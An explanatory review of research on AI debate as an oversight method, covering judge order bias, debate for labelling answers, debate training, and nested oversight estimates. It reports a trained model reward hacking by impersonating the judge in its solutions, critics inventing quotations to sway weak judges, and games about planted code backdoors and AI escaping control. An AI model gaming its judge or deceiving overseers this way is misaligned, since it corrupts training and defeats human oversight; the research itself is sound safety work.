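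Carro and colleagues presented their debates in both orders, and the order strongly affected how small AI models judged them. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. Developers who use AI judges can test for this by judging each debate twice, once in each order.

The detective debates also helped people very little overall. By design, each order had about the same number of judges, so average accuracy was about 52%, hardly better than guessing. Among the 242 people who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the rest 46%. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that. Physical evidence may also have been more prominent in the easier stories.

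Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side's arguments were biased. These participants had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the bias may have protected them, but the researchers asked about it after the verdict, so some people may have called an argument biased because they had already rejected it.

### Using debate to label answers

Developers could also use debate to produce the reward in training, where an AI judge would have to give thousands of verdicts. A judge that wrongly approves bad answers is especially harmful here, because the model learns to produce more of them.

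Elasky and colleagues measured how well debate labels answers as right or wrong, without training a model on the labels. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged the answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its own answer, so nobody had told it to lie.

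They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. If 74% of the answers are right, a judge who approves everything has 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 42 out of 100.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
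| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, mainly because the judge then did better under consultancy. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved bad answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often.

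Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairings where debate brought no gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judges stopped checking. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge did its own verification in 82% of cases after a consultancy but 31% after a debate, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. This explanation fits all five pairings, but five is a small number, and the researchers treat it as a hypothesis.

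Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model raised the consultancy score from 69 to 81 and shrank debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3. The 35B judge with a critic scored 83, slightly more than the 122B judge without one.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same benefit. At least for labelling answers, one independent critique seems to be as good as a full debate and uses fewer resources.

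However, a judge who relies on the critic will make the critic's mistakes too. Where debate helped, the judges ended up within three points of the critic's score. Most of the critics' errors came from approving wrong answers, and the critic was a copy of the model that had written the answer. When both copies make the same mistake, the judge hears no objection, just as evaluators have nothing to recheck when a system is a copy of the panel.

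### Training a model through debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a judge's verdicts to train a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the test problems on its own.

In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The model's reward was the share of votes in the solution's favour. In the debate version, the model also played a critic and wrote a short attack on the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The judge did not have the true answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy and to train a comparison model directly.

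In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to add comments impersonating the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. An evaluator who saw only the judge's votes would have mistaken this reward hacking for progress.

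With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track the true answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so in practice the baseline model's accuracy might have been far below 72.6% by the time training stopped.

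The debates themselves were less impressive. The critic sometimes pointed out a step that the solution had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but by late training it rarely did, because it earned reward only for votes against them.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which training also made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

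Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level with their normal judge. Rebuttals had not helped with the normal judge or in Elasky and colleagues' tests, so they may help mainly when the judge is very weak or the critic has learned to bluff.

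A critic that knows the right answer may still fail to convince the judge. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained it on the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

These results all come from problems whose final answer is a single correct number, and the judge had to decide only whether that number was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect in subjective tasks, and they have not yet tested debate training on those tasks.

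### As the gap in ability grows

Each of these experiments covers only one or a few gaps between judge and debater. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how well oversight would work as that gap widens. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and rated each side's strength with Elo scores. They used contests between many pairs of models to estimate how skill in each oversight game depends on a model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating.

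Their measure is the success rate of *nested oversight*. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, until the chain reaches the system that people actually want to supervise. Oversight succeeds only if every step does. These are the estimates when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

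| Game | What the overseer tries to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Defend the true answer against a stronger debater, before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is hiding their role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a vulnerability that the stronger model has planted | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping control | 9.4% |

Splitting oversight into more steps narrows the ability gap at each step but adds chances to fail. Suppose the honest side in some game has an advantage worth 400 points when the players are equally able, and that general ability carries over fully to the game. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step would succeed 50% of the time, because the gap would cancel the advantage. With two steps of 200 points, each would succeed 76% of the time, and both would succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points,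 the chance that all four succeed falls to 52%. If the honest side had no advantage, splitting the gap would lower the chance of success, from 9% in one step to 6% in two.

Debate did best of the four games, but it still failed nearly half the time, and success rates fall as the gap grows. The debate figure also comes from a harder contest than the one Irving and colleagues proposed, in which the debaters are equally capable and only the judge is weaker.

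The estimates depend on how well the fitted curves describe models outside the range tested, and on what a 400-point gap in Chatbot Arena ratings means. Those ratings are based on users' votes, so a future system might be rated only slightly above its overseer and still be far better at finding arguments the overseer can't answer.
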